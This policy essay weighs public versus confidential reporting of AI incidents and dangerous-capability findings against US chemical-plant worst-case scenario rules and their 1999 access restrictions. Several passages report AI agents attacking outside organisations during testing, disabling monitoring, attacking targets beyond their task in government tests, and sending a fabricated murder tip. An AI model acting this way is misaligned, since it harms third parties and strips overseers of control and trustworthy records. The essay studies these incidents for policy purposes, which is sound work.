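Without a register, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit has become one of the main public sources on OpenAI's incidents. Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026, two months before he sued. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) lists other targets that the state says OpenAI's agents reached, including code databases, informational websites, government databases with sensitive health information, and OpenAI's own internal systems.

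The suit also shows how little the state knew. Bonta's office said the attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and encouraged anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If SB 53 had required a report each time an agent attacked another organization, the state would have had at least a basic list of these attacks before it needed a subpoena.

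Loose definitions make incident counts harder to use. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office has also cited "at least 80 cyber incidents", but OpenAI was counting losses of control, not attacks. A register with fixed categories would show how many of the 80 were attacks.

OpenAI says it has notified the affected organizations, according to The Vanguard USA. The public has only the company's word for that. A lawsuit is a slow and one-sided way to check, because the complaint came four months after the attack and argues the plaintiffs' case. The suit may eventually force OpenAI to hand over internal records, though a judge could keep some of them sealed.

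### Confidential reports or named entries

The main argument for confidentiality is that companies will report more if reporting doesn't bring them bad publicity. This matters more for AI than for chemicals because deciding whether a model's behavior was deceptive takes more judgment than determining whether 40 pounds of gas escaped, and a company worried about publicity can usually find a reason to decide that it wasn't. Confidentiality also protects details that attackers could use before the flaw is fixed.

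American aviation has relied on a bargain of this kind since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send NASA confidential reports of unsafe events. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and it removes names before adding reports to a public database. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The bargain doesn't cover accidents, which a separate federal board investigates in public.

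The case against OpenAI gives companies some reason to want such protection. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure about agents that disabled monitoring, and a research report the company published on how hard it is to supervise capable models. Lawyers at other AI companies may well respond by advising them to publish less.

SB 53 keeps reports from the public, as aviation's system does, but unlike that system it doesn't promise that the state won't use them against the company that filed them. There is no sign yet that secrecy has encouraged anyone to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI,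 had warned that the state would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions to enforce the law. Public entries would help enforcement, because a victim who found that an incident was missing could complain.

The best evidence for public disclosure is Anthropic's search of 141,000 logs in July, which it carried out because it had heard about OpenAI's incident. It found three breaches, which led to another public disclosure and to warnings for three organizations. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report, Anthropic might never have looked. The Office of Emergency Services could have warned other developers, but SB 53 doesn't require it to do so or list developers among those who may receive a report.

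A named register could still mislead people. *Profitable Panic* compares coverage of AI incidents to coverage of plane crashes, in which rare events dominate the news and nobody mentions the flights that land safely. That is a fair complaint about a bare list of failures, because the company that searches hardest will appear to have the worst record. The problem would be easy to fix by publishing how many tests each company ran or how many logs it searched. Readers would judge Anthropic's three cases differently, for example, if they knew the company had searched 141,000 logs.

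Aviation and chemical law both suggest treating an event differently once it affects outsiders. A developer could report a near miss inside its own systems confidentially, and the state could publish the lessons without naming the developer. Once an agent has entered or disrupted somebody else's system, the victim already knows about it or should, and the argument for hiding the developer's name is much weaker. The state could publish a short entry after the developer had fixed the flaw, leave out technical details that would help an attacker, and let the victim stay anonymous.

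Each entry should give three dates: when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it, and when the developer told the victim. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia website. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. *Profitable Panic* describes a two-month gap, but Anthropic knew about the tip for only nine days before telling the police. The rest of the delay calls for better monitoring rather than a shorter deadline, because Anthropic hadn't yet noticed the tip.

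## Do AI developers publish anything like a worst-case scenario?

AI developers report whether their models have dangerous capabilities, and testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to find out. In this way the tests resemble a chemical worst-case scenario, which ignores most of a plant's safety equipment. But a plant must also estimate how far the harm would reach and how many people live within that distance. An AI developer usually reports only whether the model crossed a threshold that the developer set itself.

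### How a plant calculates its worst case

For a toxic gas, EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) sets out a calculation with six steps:

1. The plant finds the single vessel or pipe that holds the most gas. If a written rule stops workers from filling the vessel completely, the plant may use the lower amount.
2. It assumes that all of this gas escapes at ground level over ten minutes.
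3. It takes credit only for passive safeguards, such as walls, which work without people or power.
4. It assumes a light wind of 1.5 meters per second (3.4 miles per hour) and very stable air, so the gas disperses slowly.
5. It looks up how far the gas travels before thinning to its *toxic endpoint*, the concentration below which a short exposure should no longer cause serious injury.
6. It draws a circle with that radius around the vessel and counts the residents inside.

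The second step gives a simple formula:

release rate (pounds per minute) = largest quantity (pounds) / 10

The regulation, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program*, lets a plant lower this rate only for passive safeguards. If the gas would leak inside a closed building, EPA multiplies the rate by 0.55. Water sprays and emergency crews don't count, because they might not work when needed.

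The owner doesn't have to consider what could cause the release or how likely it is, so a manager can't shrink the circle by pointing out that the tank has never leaked. The assumed weather is almost as hard to change. An owner who uses a different model may assume a stronger wind only by showing that the wind at the site was always stronger during the previous three years.

Last, the plant estimates the number of residents in the circle to two significant digits, using census data or a similar source, according to EPA's *How must an owner estimate the population when defining off-site impacts?*. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Defining offsite impacts*, it must also note any schools, hospitals, prisons, parks and large workplaces in the circle, but it doesn't have to estimate how many people are in them.

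### A 90-ton chlorine tank car

Water treatment plants use chlorine as a disinfectant, and some receive it in 90-ton (180,000-pound) rail cars. Releasing a full car over ten minutes gives a rate of 18,000 pounds per minute. EPA (1999) lists chlorine's toxic endpoint as 3 parts per million. The figure comes from an emergency planning guideline for the concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or lasting harm.

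EPA's *Supplemental Risk Management Program Guidance for Wastewater Treatment Plants* gives the resulting distances for the rail car and smaller containers. Buildings and trees break up a gas cloud, so the distances are shorter in cities.

| Container | Release rate (pounds per minute) | Distance in open country (miles) | Distance in a city (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-ton rail car | 18,000 | More than 25 | 14 |
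| 17-ton tank truck | 3,400 | 12 | 5.8 |
| 1-ton cylinder | 200 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 150-pound cylinder | 15 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In a city, the rail car's circle covers about 616 square miles (π × 14²). With 2,000 residents per square mile, the plant would report that 1,200,000 people live inside it. The wind would carry a real cloud over only part of the circle, so this number isn't a forecast of casualties.

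Putting the rail car in a strong building would lower the release rate to 9,900 pounds per minute and the distance to about 10 miles, which halves the area. Switching to one-ton cylinders would cut the area by over 99 percent. The plant could still keep the same 90 tons of chlorine, in 90 cylinders, because the scenario counts only the largest vessel. This rule rewards a real improvement, since 90 cylinders are unlikely to fail at once, but it also means the worst case isn't literally the worst thing that could happen.

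### How accurate the distance needs to be

The chlorine distances look more precise than they are. EPA describes results beyond about 6 to 10 miles as "very coarse estimates", because there are almost no experiments or accident records to check them against. At the assumed wind speed, a cloud would take about four hours to drift 14 miles, and such calm weather rarely lasts long. According to EPA's *Minimum and Maximum Distance to Endpoint*, the agency's free software reports any distance above 25 miles as 25 miles. In open country, 100-ton and 250-ton tanks of chlorine would therefore get the same result.

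The chlorine industry is more critical. The Chlorine Institute's *Guidance on Estimating the Area Affected by a Chlorine Release* describes EPA's assumptions as "highly unlikely to occur" in most cases. According to the blog *Chemical Facility Security News* (2015), the industry's revised model gives much shorter distances than EPA's tool. Plants may use other models under certain conditions, so two plants with identical tanks can report different distances.

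EPA accepts much of this criticism. It strongly urges communities not to use worst-case distances for emergency planning, and recommends the milder alternative scenarios that most plants must also prepare. Those scenarios assume a stronger wind, and plants may count safeguards that need people or power to work. EPA still thinks the worst-case distances help local officials decide which plants deserve attention first. Rough distances are good enough for that if plants calculate them the same way. A standard AI scenario could be useful in the same way, even if nobody believed it predicted a real attack.

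### What developers say about dangerous capabilities

The closest AI equivalent is a finding on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which developers usually report in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concludes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it has not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

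Anthropic had recently changed its description of that threshold. The card for Opus 4.8 called the change a clarification, but the commentator Zvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it weakened the threshold, because fewer models would cross it. According to Zvi, the earlier description covered a model that could "significantly help threat actors", while the new one covered only a model that could replace scarce, world-leading experts.

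The June finding might have been enough under the older wording, but it may not have been, since a model could help with known weapons without helping anyone invent a new one. Anthropic may also be right that top experts are the scarcest resource for such a project. But a chemical company can't decide that chlorine becomes harmful at 6 parts per million instead of 3 and then report a smaller circle, because EPA sets the endpoint for every plant.

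Some findings only compare one model with another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and serious misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). It concluded overall that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compared the new model with Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing "very low alignment risk". These comparisons are reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound, but a reader who wants to know how much harm Opus 5 could do has to look up the assessment of Fable 5, which doesn't quantify the risk.

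Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports. It released a Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, and added links to it in its *System Card* (2026) for that model. Such a report can explain at length why the company thinks a risk is low, which makes it closer to an argument for safety than to a worst-case scenario, in which a plant must assume that the accident happens.

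In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The framework's 2025 edition defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical finding is therefore a serious warning, but it doesn't describe a particular attack or estimate how many people it would affect.

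That is partly because AI companies use these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards or restrict access, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber capabilities. The thresholds were not designed to help a hospital or a power company work out what to prepare for.

### Tests without safeguards

Most AI safeguards are what EPA would call active. A filter works only while the developer runs it, and a thief who copied the model's weights could run the model without it. The thief would still have a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, but might be able to train the refusals away. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is closer to a passive safeguard, since nobody has to operate it afterward. A worst-case test might fairly give credit for it if an attacker couldn't easily teach the model the missing material.

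The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published a result close to a worst case. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

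This is more informative than a threshold finding, because it comes from outside the company and gives numbers for two models. But switching off the filters doesn't necessarily remove every safeguard, since a model may still refuse some requests. And 29.2 percent is how often the model attacked in one simulation, which doesn't show how much damage a real attack would do.

The American state laws don't require developers to test models without safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer. According to METR's summary of the Code, evaluators should, where appropriate, get a version of the model with minimal safeguards, if one exists and sharing it wouldn't compromise the model's security. The Code also recommends at least 20 business days of access before release.

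Most plants covered by EPA's rules must prepare both a worst case and a milder case, and AI developers could publish both. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Results for both on the same test would show how much difference the extra safeguards made.

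A chemical plant's operator can calculate its worst case without releasing any chemicals, but an AI evaluator has to run the dangerous model, and the test itself can cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test with reduced safeguards. A rule that required more of these tests would therefore also have to require secure places to run them.

### The missing step from capability to harm

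EPA can estimate how far away a given quantity of chlorine could injure people because scientists know how the gas spreads and what concentration is harmful. Census data can then be used to count the residents within that distance. There is no agreed model for estimating the number of victims from an AI system's score on a hacking test.

The harm depends heavily on factors outside the model, including who uses it, which target they choose, how well the target defends itself and how quickly it recovers. The long attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, while a much simpler one that shut down a hospital's computers could harm patients. In a chlorine release, by contrast, nobody chooses where the gas goes, and the people downwind can't fix a flaw that makes them vulnerable to it.

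Researchers who favor more disclosure accept that the science of AI risk is weak. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) refer to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" and write that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to adopt safety documentation like the nuclear industry's, but concede that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks "can seem unclear" compared with those of nuclear risks.

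Disagreement about likelihood shouldn't by itself rule out a worst-case scenario, because EPA's version ignores likelihood. Kierans and colleagues give a reason to ignore it, citing research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. If a rule specifies in advance which accident to study, a company can't overlook it by deciding that it's too unlikely.

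EPA can ignore likelihood in its worst-case scenario only because the size of the vessel limits the harm. A 90-ton rail car can't release more than 90 tons. A model has no obvious limit of this kind, since people can copy it and run it against many targets at once. Without some limit, the worst case for almost any capable model might be a catastrophe affecting everyone, which would be useless for comparing models. An AI scenario would need an artificial limit, such as one attacker with a fixed budget.

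### Fifty casualties or $1 billion

The state laws count a risk as catastrophic above a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. At first sight, this threshold could serve as AI's equivalent of the toxic endpoint.

The 50-casualty figure in the state laws can't quite do the job of chlorine's endpoint. The endpoint applies to the air that one person breathes, so a plant can use it to work out who would be in danger. The casualty figure is the total for a whole incident, so a developer would already need an estimate of the harm to tell whether its model might exceed it, and the laws don't explain how to make one.

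The 50-person figure would also be poor at distinguishing larger hazards from smaller ones. In the city with 2,000 residents per square mile, about 11,000 people live inside the circle for a one-ton chlorine cylinder, compared with 1,200,000 for the rail car. On a form with only a yes-or-no question about whether more than 50 people were in reach, the answer would be yes for both. Companies also don't have to use the state's figure for their own thresholds. An accident that killed 200 people would be far above California's level but below the one in OpenAI's 2025 framework.

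Another difficulty is that the laws cover the risk that a model will "contribute to" such an incident. A chlorine leak causes a poisoning, but a model might give one useful answer to criminals who would have succeeded without it.

The state figure might work better as the starting point for a scenario. Banks sometimes run a *reverse stress test*, in which they assume their own failure and ask what could have caused it. A developer could likewise start from 50 casualties and describe what would have to happen for its model to help cause them. It could report in general terms which steps the model had completed in tests, which would still need skilled people or materials, and which safeguards would have to be overcome. This wouldn't produce a number, but readers could see which obstacles remained and whether the next model had removed one.

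### What a standard AI scenario would have to specify

For results that people could compare, someone other than the developer would have to fix at least these conditions:

- **The version of the model:** which safeguards evaluators remove, and which tools the model can use.
- **The attacker:** how many people are using the model, how skilled they are and how much money they have.
- **The effort:** how long each attempt lasts, how much computing power it uses and how many attempts the model gets.
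- **The target:** a simulated organization with the same defenses in every test.
- **The baseline:** what the same attackers achieve without the model.
- **The harm:** a published table that converts a successful attack into people affected or money lost.

A developer that could choose the number of attempts could make the same model look fairly safe or quite dangerous. If the model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 10 percent for 10 attempts and 63 percent for 100.

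Suppose a regulator builds a simulated power company that serves 200,000 homes and gives each model 100 attempts to attack it. One model cuts off the power once. Just as EPA assumes that the tank fails, the regulator would assume that this successful attack happens. If the regulator's table sets the outage at two days, the developer would report 400,000 household-days without power. The same attackers might cause none without the model. The result would not be a prediction, but the regulator could run the same test on a second developer's model.

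The regulator's choices would be open to dispute, particularly the length of the outage. They would also go out of date faster than EPA's chlorine table, because real companies improve their defenses. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers tie any threshold to a clear goal and be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. A scenario meant to help power companies prepare might therefore need a different target from one meant to compare developers.

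Cyberattacks would be the easiest worst-case scenarios to start with, because evaluators can simulate an attack from beginning to end. They can't safely do that with a biological weapon. They can test whether a model gives accurate advice, but not whether someone who followed it would make a pathogen that spreads. The number of victims would depend mostly on how far the pathogen spread.

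## Why did the United States restrict access to chemical worst-case scenarios?

The Clean Air Act required risk management plans to be public, including their worst-case scenarios. EPA intended to put the plans online, but the FBI warned that terrorists could search them for targets, and in 1999 Congress passed a law restricting access to the scenarios. Since 2000, people have been able to read the full scenarios for a limited number of plants, on paper in supervised reading rooms. Officials had little evidence that publication would help an attacker or prevent accidents, and there is not much more today.

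### EPA's plan to publish

EPA needed the public to read the plans because its 1996 rules let plants choose many of their own safety measures, and it counted partly on publicity to make them careful. EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) explains that for many plants already following other safety rules, preparing the scenarios and a public plan might be the only significant new requirements.

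EPA designed an electronic form to collect all the risk management plans in one database, and many members of its advisory committee wanted the database on the internet. Security agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search it for plants to attack without leaving a record. This history comes from *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), EPA and the Department of Justice's proposed rule on access to the scenarios.

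The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made the same objection in May 1999 in *The Clean Air Acts Federal Terrorist Assistance Program*. It wrongly said that the scenarios gave the number of deaths and injuries from an accident. The campaigning website MapCruzin, by contrast, blamed industry for the opposition and called terrorism a pretext. It pointed out that EPA still planned to publish each plant's name, address and chemicals, along with the free software for calculating a scenario.

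EPA agreed to post the plans without the scenarios, but recent amendments to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) seemed to require it to give the scenarios in electronic form to anyone who asked. Whoever received them could have put them online.

### The 1999 Act

Congress responded with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which became law on August 5, 1999. It exempted the scenarios from FOIA for one year, and indefinitely if the government issued access rules within that year. The President first had to assess how much posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of crime, and how strongly publicity would encourage plants to prevent accidents. The rules then had to minimize the risks of both crime and accidents, but the Act didn't specify what to do if reducing one increased the other.

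The Act bars officials, including volunteers on local emergency planning committees, from giving the public the scenario pages of a plan, EPA's database of scenarios, or a state or national ranking of plants based on those scenarios. Willful violations are punishable by fines totaling up to $1 million a year, but not by prison.

Officials may still share the same facts in another form. A committee member could tell a public meeting how far chlorine from a local rail car might travel and how many people live within that distance, but handing out a photocopy of the page with those numbers would be illegal. EPA found that the penalties made many officials unwilling to obtain or discuss the scenarios.

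Companies could still publish their own scenarios, and by August 2000 about 1,000 of the roughly 15,000 plants with plans had told EPA that they had done so. The Act also required most plants to hold one public meeting about their plans, though small businesses could post a summary instead. It also took propane and other fuels held for retail sale off the list, so many fuel dealers no longer needed a plan.

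Some people who worried about terrorism thought the Act was too weak. In *Internet, EPA and Terrorism*, Logomasini complained that Congress had weakened a bill by Senator James Inhofe, and that the final version didn't forbid everyone from posting the scenarios online.

### Weighing attacks against accidents

President Clinton asked the Department of Justice to assess the security risk and EPA to assess the safety benefit. Both finished in April 2000.

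The Department of Justice (2000) concluded that posting the scenarios would increase the risk of an attack. Its reasoning was that terrorists wanted weapons of mass destruction, which are hard to make or buy, but could get a similar effect by blowing open a tank near a city. It divided the information into three groups by how much it would help them:

- **Most useful:** the distance the chemical would travel, the number of residents, the schools and hospitals nearby, and maps, because an attacker could use these to compare plants.
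- **Less useful:** the chemical, the amount released and the way the release happens.
- **Least useful:** the plant's safety equipment, much of which other parts of the plan already described.

Nobody had yet carried out such an attack in the United States. The department relied on two plots by domestic groups that authorities had stopped in the previous two years, and on attacks abroad, including some in Bosnia. Critics argued that the American cases were irrelevant because the criminals knew the plants personally. In their final rule that August, the Department of Justice and EPA (2000) replied that the cases at least showed that criminals in the country had considered this kind of attack. The cases do show that, but they don't show that the criminals needed published scenarios.

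EPA had more evidence of harm, because accidents were already happening. Plants with risk management plans reported about 1,900 serious accidents between mid-1994 and mid-1999. These accidents killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and forced 221,000 to evacuate or shelter. Almost 80 percent of the accidents happened at plants that already had to follow a federal workplace standard for preventing them.

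EPA's evidence that publication would prevent accidents was weaker. The agency relied mainly on the fall in releases reported to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), and found that plants the press had called the worst polluters cut their releases more than others did. Even plants with fairly low releases made larger cuts if they had received bad press. But Bui's later study of refineries suggests that other regulation probably caused much of the overall fall. Routine pollution is also easier to track and reduce than the chance of a rare accident.

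Neither assessment quantified the risk or the benefit, and the agencies admitted that they didn't have enough data. A rough calculation shows how difficult this was. The 33 deaths come to 6.6 a year. Suppose publication would prevent a tenth of them, or 0.66 deaths a year, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. Publication would then cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than 0.066 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,500, which is too small a change for anyone to measure.

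The agencies decided against unrestricted publication because they thought that an attack would probably do far more damage than an accident, and that posting the scenarios would create a security risk immediately, while any safety benefit would take time. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the risk was larger than the benefit.

### What people can still read

The final rule, *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), set up *graded disclosure*, in which the public, affected people and officials get different levels of detail. It is in the Code of Federal Regulations and was still in force in August 2026.

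| Information | Who can get it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Full scenarios for plants anywhere in the country | Anyone with government photo ID | On paper in a federal reading room, for up to 10 plants per calendar month |
| Full scenarios for local plants | Anyone who shows where they live or work | On paper in a federal reading room, with no monthly limit |
| Full scenarios for local plants, closer to home | Anyone, if a local committee or related agency chooses to offer them | On paper; local agencies don't have to check ID or limit the number |
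| Whether an address might be in a danger zone | Anyone in the United States | Online, by phone or by mail |
| Some assumptions, such as wind speed, terrain and safety equipment | Anyone | Online |
| Full scenarios in electronic form | Federal, state and local officials, for preventing, planning for or responding to accidents | From EPA |
| Full scenarios with plant names | Qualified researchers, who may not pass them on | From EPA |

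A plant counts as local if it, or any part of its danger zone, is in the district of the visitor's local emergency planning committee. Someone who lives near one plant and works near another can therefore see both without using any of the 10.

The rule required at least 50 reading rooms across the country, and the government set up 55, according to a Federal Register notice on FR Tracker. Visitors sign in, and those using the monthly allowance must certify that they haven't gone over it. They can take handwritten notes but can't copy the pages by machine or remove them. Some rooms required an appointment at least three days ahead, according to the EPA and Department of Justice fact sheet *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000).

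The monthly limit makes it slow to rebuild the national list. At 10 plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read the scenarios for 15,000 plants, though 125 people could do it in one year. The agencies accepted the risk that someone would post handwritten notes online. They thought copying everything out would take too much work and readers would trust the notes less than an official document.

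But an attacker doesn't need the whole list. The Department of Justice thought that working out a scenario from other public information would take significant effort and know-how, but EPA thought skilled and motivated people could do it "with relative ease". If EPA was right, the restrictions hindered ordinary residents more than well-prepared attackers.

### Whether residents used the reading rooms

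There seems to be no published count of visitors. The reading rooms could produce one from their sign-in sheets, but they may keep the sheets for no more than three years.

EPA's assessment gives reasons to expect few visitors. About 560,000 sites had to report their chemicals to local committees, but the roughly 3,200 committees received only about 3,500 requests a year for that information, or about one each. Very few people came to the meetings that the 1999 Act required, even when personally invited. Companies reached more people when they took the information to places people already visited, such as a shopping mall. By contrast, the Scorecard website received more than half a million page views a month for its TRI data.

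The agencies expected the reading rooms to do better than the committees, because EPA would publicize them on its website and the scenarios were easier to understand than an inventory form. But a resident still had to learn that the rooms existed, find out which plants to ask about, and travel to a federal office. The online address search doesn't name those plants, so people have to ask the contact it lists.

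### After September 11, 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, EPA also took the rest of the risk management plans off its website, including each plant's accident history and safety program. People could still request those parts under FOIA and see the scenarios in the reading rooms.

Congress then created new kinds of protected information. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 barred the government from disclosing "critical infrastructure information" that companies gave it voluntarily. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, warned that the definition could cover almost anything useful to an attacker, including a plant's safety record. It reports that federal energy regulators used the designation to withhold safety plans for a proposed gas terminal from Connecticut's attorney general.

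The 1999 Act ordered the Justice Department to study security at chemical plants. The Center for Effective Government's *A Plan of Mismanagement of Information* notes that the department's interim report was confidential and that Congress hardly reacted to it. The federal government didn't regulate security at chemical plants generally until 2007, so for eight years it restricted information that might attract an attacker to a plant without generally requiring plants to improve their protection.

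The 2007 rules created a category called *chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* for the security assessments and plans that high-risk plants sent to the Department of Homeland Security. Only people with a need to know could see them. The U.S. Congress passed a longer-term law for the program in 2014 but let it expire in 2023. The case for secrecy is stronger for these documents than for the worst-case scenarios, because a security plan may show how to get past the guards, while a scenario describes who would be hurt. The program left in place the plants' duty to report to EPA.

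### The explosion in West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer business in West, Texas, detonated ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. In August, President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety, and people who wanted more disclosure often cited the disaster.

The 2013 explosion at the West Fertilizer Company in Texas is weaker evidence against the 1999 restrictions than it seems. The company had a risk management plan, but it covered only ammonia, because EPA's list for these plans doesn't include ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded. Firefighters who read the full worst-case scenario would have learned nothing about ammonium nitrate. The company had reported it on its state inventory form, which the public could request at the time. The failure seems to have been that the people who needed to understand the danger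 did not, even though some of the information was available.

In 2014 Greg Abbott, the attorney general of Texas, restricted access to the state's chemical inventory records because of the risk of terrorism. Three years later, Hurricane Harvey flooded the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby and cut the power to its refrigeration. Chemicals that had to stay cold caught fire, and the fumes made police officers and medical staff sick.

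Bratspies, Lamdan and Flatt argue in *Community Right to Know Act* that Abbott's decision sent these responders into danger without knowing what the plant held. This is the most direct claim that secrecy injured people, but it is incomplete. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA) requires plants to send their inventory to the fire department regardless of what a state tells the public. Showing that secrecy caused the injuries would require evidence that the responders didn't have the inventory, or that a better-informed public would have changed what the responders did. Neighbors deciding whether to leave had a clearer complaint, since they depended on what officials and the company chose to tell them.

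### The 2024 rule and the plan to repeal it

In 2017 the Obama administration issued a rule requiring plants to give the public chemical hazard information, but the first Trump administration repealed that requirement in December 2019, before plants had to comply. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* describes the changes since then. The Biden administration restored many of the 2017 requirements in a rule it published in March 2024, and plants have until May 10, 2027, to comply with its public information requirement.

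Under the 2024 rule, people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant can ask it for the names of its regulated chemicals, their safety data sheets, its accident history and details of its emergency program. The plant must provide these within 45 days. The rule doesn't give people the full worst-case scenario, which the 1999 Act still restricts. The rule is useful mainly because it lets them ask the plant directly instead of visiting a reading room or making a FOIA request.

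The second Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and on February 24, 2026, it published a proposed revision, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The proposal would end the right to request information from plants. EPA would instead share a fixed list of information, without the scenarios, through its online Public Data Tool. It would also remove the tool's map and let people search only by county or plant name, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026).

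EPA cites security as its reason. Without a map, an attacker would find it harder to spot a cluster of plants near a city but could still search county by county. A resident near a county line would have to search both counties and then work out how far away each plant is.

Opponents of the proposal filed comments. In *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, Chernila and Pacenza (2026) accused EPA of ignoring the suppression of information. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, pointed out that more than 177 million Americans live in at least one worst-case zone. That is about half the population, though a single accident would affect only part of a zone.

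EPA had expected to finish the rule in late 2026, according to an earlier Mondaq article. At the end of August, EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page still led with the February proposal. The 2024 rule remains in force until a final rule replaces it, and its requirement to answer residents is due to start in May 2027.

### Evidence that publication or secrecy did harm

No public evidence shows that anyone has used a published worst-case scenario to attack an American plant. This is only weak evidence that publication is safe, because such attacks are rare and the government never posted the full database. About 1,000 companies released their own scenarios, but companies with little to hide were probably more likely to volunteer, so their experience is also limited evidence.

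The best argument for the restrictions is that a searchable list would save an attacker the work of comparing thousands of plants, and the government couldn't take the list back once people had copied it. This argument doesn't depend on a past attack. It is strongest for the rankings and the database and weaker for a single plant's scenario, because an attacker who has already chosen a plant doesn't need help comparing it with others.

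The best argument for publication is that it can reduce the danger from both accidents and terrorism. If neighbors persuade a water company to replace its chlorine with a safer disinfectant, neither an accident nor an attack can release a cloud of chlorine gas. The Center for Progressive Reform reports that the number of plants with more than 10,000 people in their danger zone fell by 18 percent in the program's early years, and that many had switched to safer chemicals or processes. But the full scenarios were restricted during nearly all of that time. Some plants may have acted because their managers learned of the danger while preparing a scenario, or because they feared terrorism after 2001.

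There is no good estimate of how many deaths secrecy has caused. Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to EPA figures cited in Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*. This 45 percent drop shows that accidents can become less common while access to the scenarios is restricted, but not whether they would have fallen faster if residents had been able to look up the scenarios at home.

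## Should findings about dangerous AI capabilities be public?

Most people who have written about this question want some findings published and some details withheld. They disagree about which details to withhold and who should have to justify publishing or withholding them. Some want publication unless there is a specific reason against it, some would tell only the government, and others would give each audience a different amount of detail. The dispute over chemical worst-case scenarios suggests four tests for deciding what to publish, and the results depend heavily on the kind of finding.

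### Publication by default

The case for publication comes mainly from computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Specialists now use "security by obscurity" as a criticism of systems that depend on attackers not knowing the design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI researchers can learn from this experience.

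Critics of security through obscurity accept that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so an attacker may find it anyway, and an owner who trusted in secrecy then has no other protection. Secrecy also keeps out people who might have found the flaw first and reported it, and leaves other designers to repeat the mistake.

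Hall and colleagues give anonymized data as an example. Companies and governments used to publish supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix viewing histories. Some experts had doubts early on, but organizations took the risk seriously only after researchers showed they could identify people in the data. This suggests that a published attack can change behavior when a general warning doesn't. But Hall and colleagues admit that much of their field's approach survives as "folklore and institutional memory", so their case rests more on professional judgment than on measured effects.

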